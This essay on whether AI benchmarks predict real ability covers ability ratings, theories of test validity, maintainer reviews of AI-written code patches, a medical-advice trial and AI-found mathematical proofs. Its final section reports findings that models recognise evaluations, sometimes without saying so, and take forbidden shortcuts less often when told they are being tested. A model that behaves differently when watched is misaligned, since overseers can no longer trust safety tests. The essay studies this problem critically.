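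ADeLe's predictions were good even on new benchmarks, though still wrong for about one pair of items in four. Their accuracy fell most for reasoning models. It dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection has too few very hard items and lacks some kinds of item.

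The results are weaker evidence that models have 18 separate abilities. Six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18. Two of the 18 rate how unusual an item is and how long it would take a person, which are not abilities. A program could also predict success fairly well just by learning which items are hard for every model. Still, the method gives a tester a reason to expect success on one new item and failure on another, which an overall score can't do.

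The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also depended heavily on several other abilities. In a later analysis, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were said to measure with what they did measure. Nine got a validity score of 0%, and the highest score was 40%, for SciBench.

### Puzzles and people's preferences

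Some researchers doubt that tests of general intelligence predict much. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often used to test machine intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not always get better ratings. The researchers conclude that evaluation should measure how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that an inner property called intelligence explains its performance.

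The comparison is weak evidence that the puzzles fail to predict ability. Dhar and colleagues present it in charts and give no correlation coefficient, so a reader can't tell how weak the relationship is or whether it could be due to chance. LMArena also measures which answers people like, and voters may prefer a friendly, well-organised answer to a correct one, so the two rankings could differ even if the puzzles do predict ability.

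They propose instead using a model's average performance over tasks drawn from everything it might have to do. This avoids disputes about intelligence but requires a good sample of tasks. Dhar and colleagues state that the error in this average shrinks with the total number of items across all tasks. However, an earlier step in their proof includes an error term that shrinks only with the number of tasks, and their final formula omits it. If a model's accuracy varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 20 random tasks will have a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many items each task has.

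### What would make it true that a model can reason

Whether any of these patterns justifies saying "this model can reason" depends on what makes a test valid. Psychologists have three main theories of validity, and Freiesleben (2026) applies them to language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability is defined by its place in a network of lawful relations, which they called a nomological network. Before testing whether a model can reason, researchers would list the tasks that involve reasoning and the abilities that should correlate with it. In people, reasoning includes continuing sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. It correlates with working memory but is largely independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers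 would build several tests of each task, check that tests of the same task agree, and combine them into a reasoning score. They would be justified in claiming that the score measures reasoning if, across many models, it correlated with working memory and not with emotional intelligence.

Current models might well fail this check. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning but badly on working memory. If nearly all scores rise together, a reasoning score may be no more closely related to scores on other reasoning tests than to scores on tests of something else. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which is only a small difference to justify separate names such as "mathematics" and "reasoning".

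Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted the focus from whether a test measures an ability to whether a particular use of its score is justified. On their theory, someone who says that a model can reason has to defend each step from its answers to a decision. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms would need evidence that the scoring is right, that the items represent a wider set of problems, that success on those problems carries over to tax forms, and that the consequences of mistakes are acceptable. The same score might justify this use but not another. Freiesleben objects that the theory does little to explain what reasoning is. That is a drawback for a scientist, but the company may not need such an explanation.

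The most demanding theory, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues published in 2004, holds that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the model and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone cannot establish this. Interventions on a model's internals might, and have come close for narrow skills, as with the small network that adds on a circle. Freiesleben points out that nobody has found a comparable mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning, and he doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute.

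He concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's theory is the best foundation for current research. It gives the word "reasoning" more content than an argument about use does, without requiring reasoning to exist as a thing inside the model. He would start from the human network, because people will interpret "reasoning" in the human sense anyway, and revise it where models differ. When results conflict with the network, either the test or the theory could be wrong, and he would usually suspect the test first.

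Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a real ability causes the scores, the right correlations should follow, so checking for them is at least a necessary step. If there is no such ability, correlations that match the human pattern still partly justify using the same word for models as for humans. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the correlations in a network come from comparing models with one another. A shortcut that worked on every reasoning test, and that better models used more skilfully, could produce the expected pattern and still fail on an unfamiliar problem.

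## Evidence from real work and unsolved problems

Correlations between benchmarks show how well one test predicts another. Anyone deploying a model also needs to know whether any test predicts its performance on the job. Researchers have studied this most closely in software, where many benchmark items come from real work and the people who normally judge that work can also judge a model's.

### Patches that pass the tests

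Anyone can propose a change, or patch, to an open-source program. A maintainer of the program reads the patch and either merges it into the official code or asks for improvements. SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks use automatic tests instead of a maintainer's review. OpenAI found that some of these tests are too strict, but they can also miss faults that a maintainer would notice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two ways of judging a patch. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found in an earlier trial that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Partly to understand why, it gave 18 tasks from that trial to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. One was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, counting an emoji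 made up of several computer symbols as one.

The agent never saw the tests, and METR discarded runs in which it found the human solution online. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do the task correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a patch that passed, a third of the time the original work took.

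The model's score on the automatic tests was about what its results on METR's own benchmark would lead us to expect. It succeeded about half the time on benchmark tasks that take people an hour, and 38% of the time on real tasks that take slightly longer. Its success rate fell to zero only when the work had to be ready to merge rather than just pass the tests. But the sample was tiny, both projects have unusually strict rules, the agent was basic, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

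In a larger study, METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The automatic tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

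On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good patches by models as often as good patches by people. If they recognised some of the human patches, the 68% is too high and the models look worse than they should.

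Some of the rejected patches ignored the project's conventions or were badly written. Others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The mix of faults varied between models with similar scores. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 60 to 63 patches that passed the tests, but GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality, a difference the test results did not show.

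METR also asked whether the gap was growing. The models' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their automatic score, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

### Scoring by the maintainers' standard

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that builds the maintainers' judgement into the scoring. More than 20 experienced maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which cover faults so serious that a maintainer would refuse the patch. (Cognition sells an AI programmer called Devin, so it knows this kind of work well but also has a commercial interest in how people measure it.)

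Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version of the benchmark in October, with larger tasks from more projects and more for the model to work out. Cognition contrasts these tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another programming benchmark, in which the model must write a faster version of software for comparing networks. The instructions for that task list what to include, what to leave out and several awkward cases, and state that the result must be at least 5,000 times faster. FrontierCode's instructions are meant to be closer to what a busy colleague would write. For example, if they mention a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should find and fix both.

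A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted total of the remaining criteria. The table shows some models' results on the new version and on the previous version, 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
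| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 was about three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version and 19 points behind on the new one, where it also scored below Grok 4.7. The old version may not have tested much of what separates these models. But Cognition changed the size of the tasks, their variety and the grading criteria all at once, so the scores don't show which change widened the gap.

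Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, scored 49.1%, the highest figure in the company's comparison. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. The 49.1% is an average of partial marks, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. But no patch can earn more than full marks, so at least about 49% of the model's patches must have cleared every blocker. That is far better than METR's first study would have suggested, on tasks that are probably harder. The result also shows how quickly findings about older models go out of date.

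The same Anthropic page gives results for the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, and for the exam questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 in both, from 17.9% to 41.3% on the projects and from 65.6% to 74.2% on the exam. However, Fable 5.1 scored eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the exam and three points lower on the freelance projects. A large improvement on an exam may well come with an improvement at work, but a moderate exam lead over a rival is a poor guide to which model will do the job better.

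### Medical advice in conversation

In medicine, a randomised trial at Oxford compared what a model can do alone with what people can do with its help. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, led the trial and published it with Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

The 1,298 participants, all members of the British public, read medical scenarios that doctors had written. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

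When the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, the models on average identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Judging by the transcripts, people often left out details that the model needed, and they didn't always pick out the right condition when the model mentioned it among other suggestions. Standard tests of medical knowledge had not predicted these failures. Simulated conversations in which a language model played the patient had not predicted them either, presumably because a simulated patient describes its symptoms more helpfully than a worried person does.

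All three models date from 2024, so these percentages don't describe the models people consult at the end of 2026. The comparison with the control group still provides evidence that a benchmark can't. Despite the model's score of 94.9%, participants with access to it had no measurable advantage over those using a search engine.

### Two reasons for a gap

A model that passes a test can disappoint in use either because it lacks the capacity people inferred from the test, or because it has that capacity but the work also requires something the test left out. Both happen in the software studies. Some patches pass the tests without solving the problem, so they are wrongly counted as successes. Others solve the problem but lack documentation. In those cases, the model may have had no trouble with the programming and simply not known, or not inferred, that the project requires documentation.

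METR's researchers do not claim that the models in the 2026 study were unable to write acceptable patches, and they think better instructions could fix many of the faults. Each model also had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after the maintainer comments on it. A further experiment could give the model those comments too. If it then produced an acceptable patch, the first rejection would be weak evidence about its ability to program. If it kept failing after several rounds of clear advice, a missing capacity would be the better explanation.

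In the medical trial, the answer depends on how one describes the task. The models could usually name a likely condition from a full written description, so the poor results with participants don't show that they lacked this ability. But anyone who offers medical advice to the public also needs to ask questions until an incomplete account is complete enough, and giving a model the whole scenario at once doesn't test that skill. The trial is therefore decent evidence that these models lacked a dependable capacity to advise ordinary people, even if they knew the medicine. Poor communication can't be the only problem, because the models' advice on what to do was right only 56.3% of the time when they had all the information.

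The distinction matters less to a user, who gets a bad result either way, than to someone deciding what to do about it. A developer can supply missing instructions in an afternoon but may need a new model to supply a missing capacity. For someone assessing dangerous abilities, poor results in ordinary use are weak evidence that a model is safe if a skilled user could supply whatever was missing.

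The way models are trained also gives reason to expect tests to consistently overstate their abilities. Developers train models with automatic rewards for correct results, which works best when a computer can check those results. METR suggests that models may therefore become better at the parts of a job that tests measure than at the rest. Documentation and readable code are harder to reward automatically, though developers can use other models to judge them. The rise in FrontierCode scores suggests that such qualities can improve quickly too.

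### Problems nobody had solved

So far, the evidence from real work has mostly been a reason to discount test scores. The strongest evidence against discounting them comes from recent mathematics. A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, because its training data can't contain one.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the best known of these problems. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

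ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, given how their frequency declines.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed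 the proof with his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and also confirmed a more general result and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

Lean removes most of the doubts that surround a benchmark score. Its checker rejects a faulty argument, however persuasive, and gives no credit for resemblance to a stored answer. People still need to confirm that the final theorem is the one they care about, but they can do so by reading a short statement and its definitions instead of millions of lines. The proof also establishes the Riemann hypothesis for every zero, which no amount of testing could do. By 2021, David Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked more than 12 trillion zeros by computer and found that all of them fit the hypothesis, but infinitely many remained unchecked.

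Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how much work certain calculations need. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are

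determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc.

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of many products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a table with 20 rows and 20 columns. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, in the sense that no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026), a specialist in the field, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

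These results establish that current AI systems can produce new, correct mathematics at the highest level. Neither contamination nor luck can explain them. A model might guess the right one of four options, but not a long proof in which every step has to be right. The models surely drew on ideas from the published literature, but so do mathematicians, who had that literature for decades without finding either proof. A second proof of VP ≠ VNP, from another company, suggests that more than one model has this capacity, unless the later proof borrowed from the earlier one. Anthropic also reports that its latest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, so the successes are not confined to pure mathematics.

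Solutions to unsolved problems are much weaker evidence of reliability than of capacity. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, but as evidence about Claude it is a single success. Suppose a model finds a proof of some theorem once in a thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding a proof, and Lean will reject the failures. Someone who asks the same model once, without a checker, has a 0.1% chance of getting a valid proof. A model can have an extraordinary ability and also make mistakes that most people wouldn't. The top models of November 2026, for example, still repeatedly failed a few of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

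It is also unclear how many attempts failed, because companies announce the problems their models solve but not the total number attempted. This doesn't weaken the claim that models can solve some famous problems, but nobody can use a list of successes to calculate the chance that a model will solve a particular problem. A mathematician would want to know that chance before spending money on an attempt.

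Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was therefore the joint work of an expert, a model and a proof checker, and it doesn't show that the model would have succeeded with a less knowledgeable partner. But expert guidance can't be the whole explanation, because excellent mathematicians had worked on the problem for well over a century without such a model. The medical trial shows how much the partner can matter. A user who can't tell a promising suggestion from a useless one may get little out of a model that a specialist finds very useful.

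### Tests of conduct

Some tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, such as whether it takes forbidden shortcuts when it has the chance. A good result may not carry over to real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that awareness of evaluation was significant and that the model did not always mention it. Its later card for Mythos 5.2 is quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, these percentages don't show how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A small experiment in peralice (2026),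 *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect can be large, because the model tested took shortcuts much less often when told that its behaviour was being tested. The author calls this result very tentative. Adding more items of the same kind would not solve the problem, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Testers need to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or compare the results with how the model behaves in real use.
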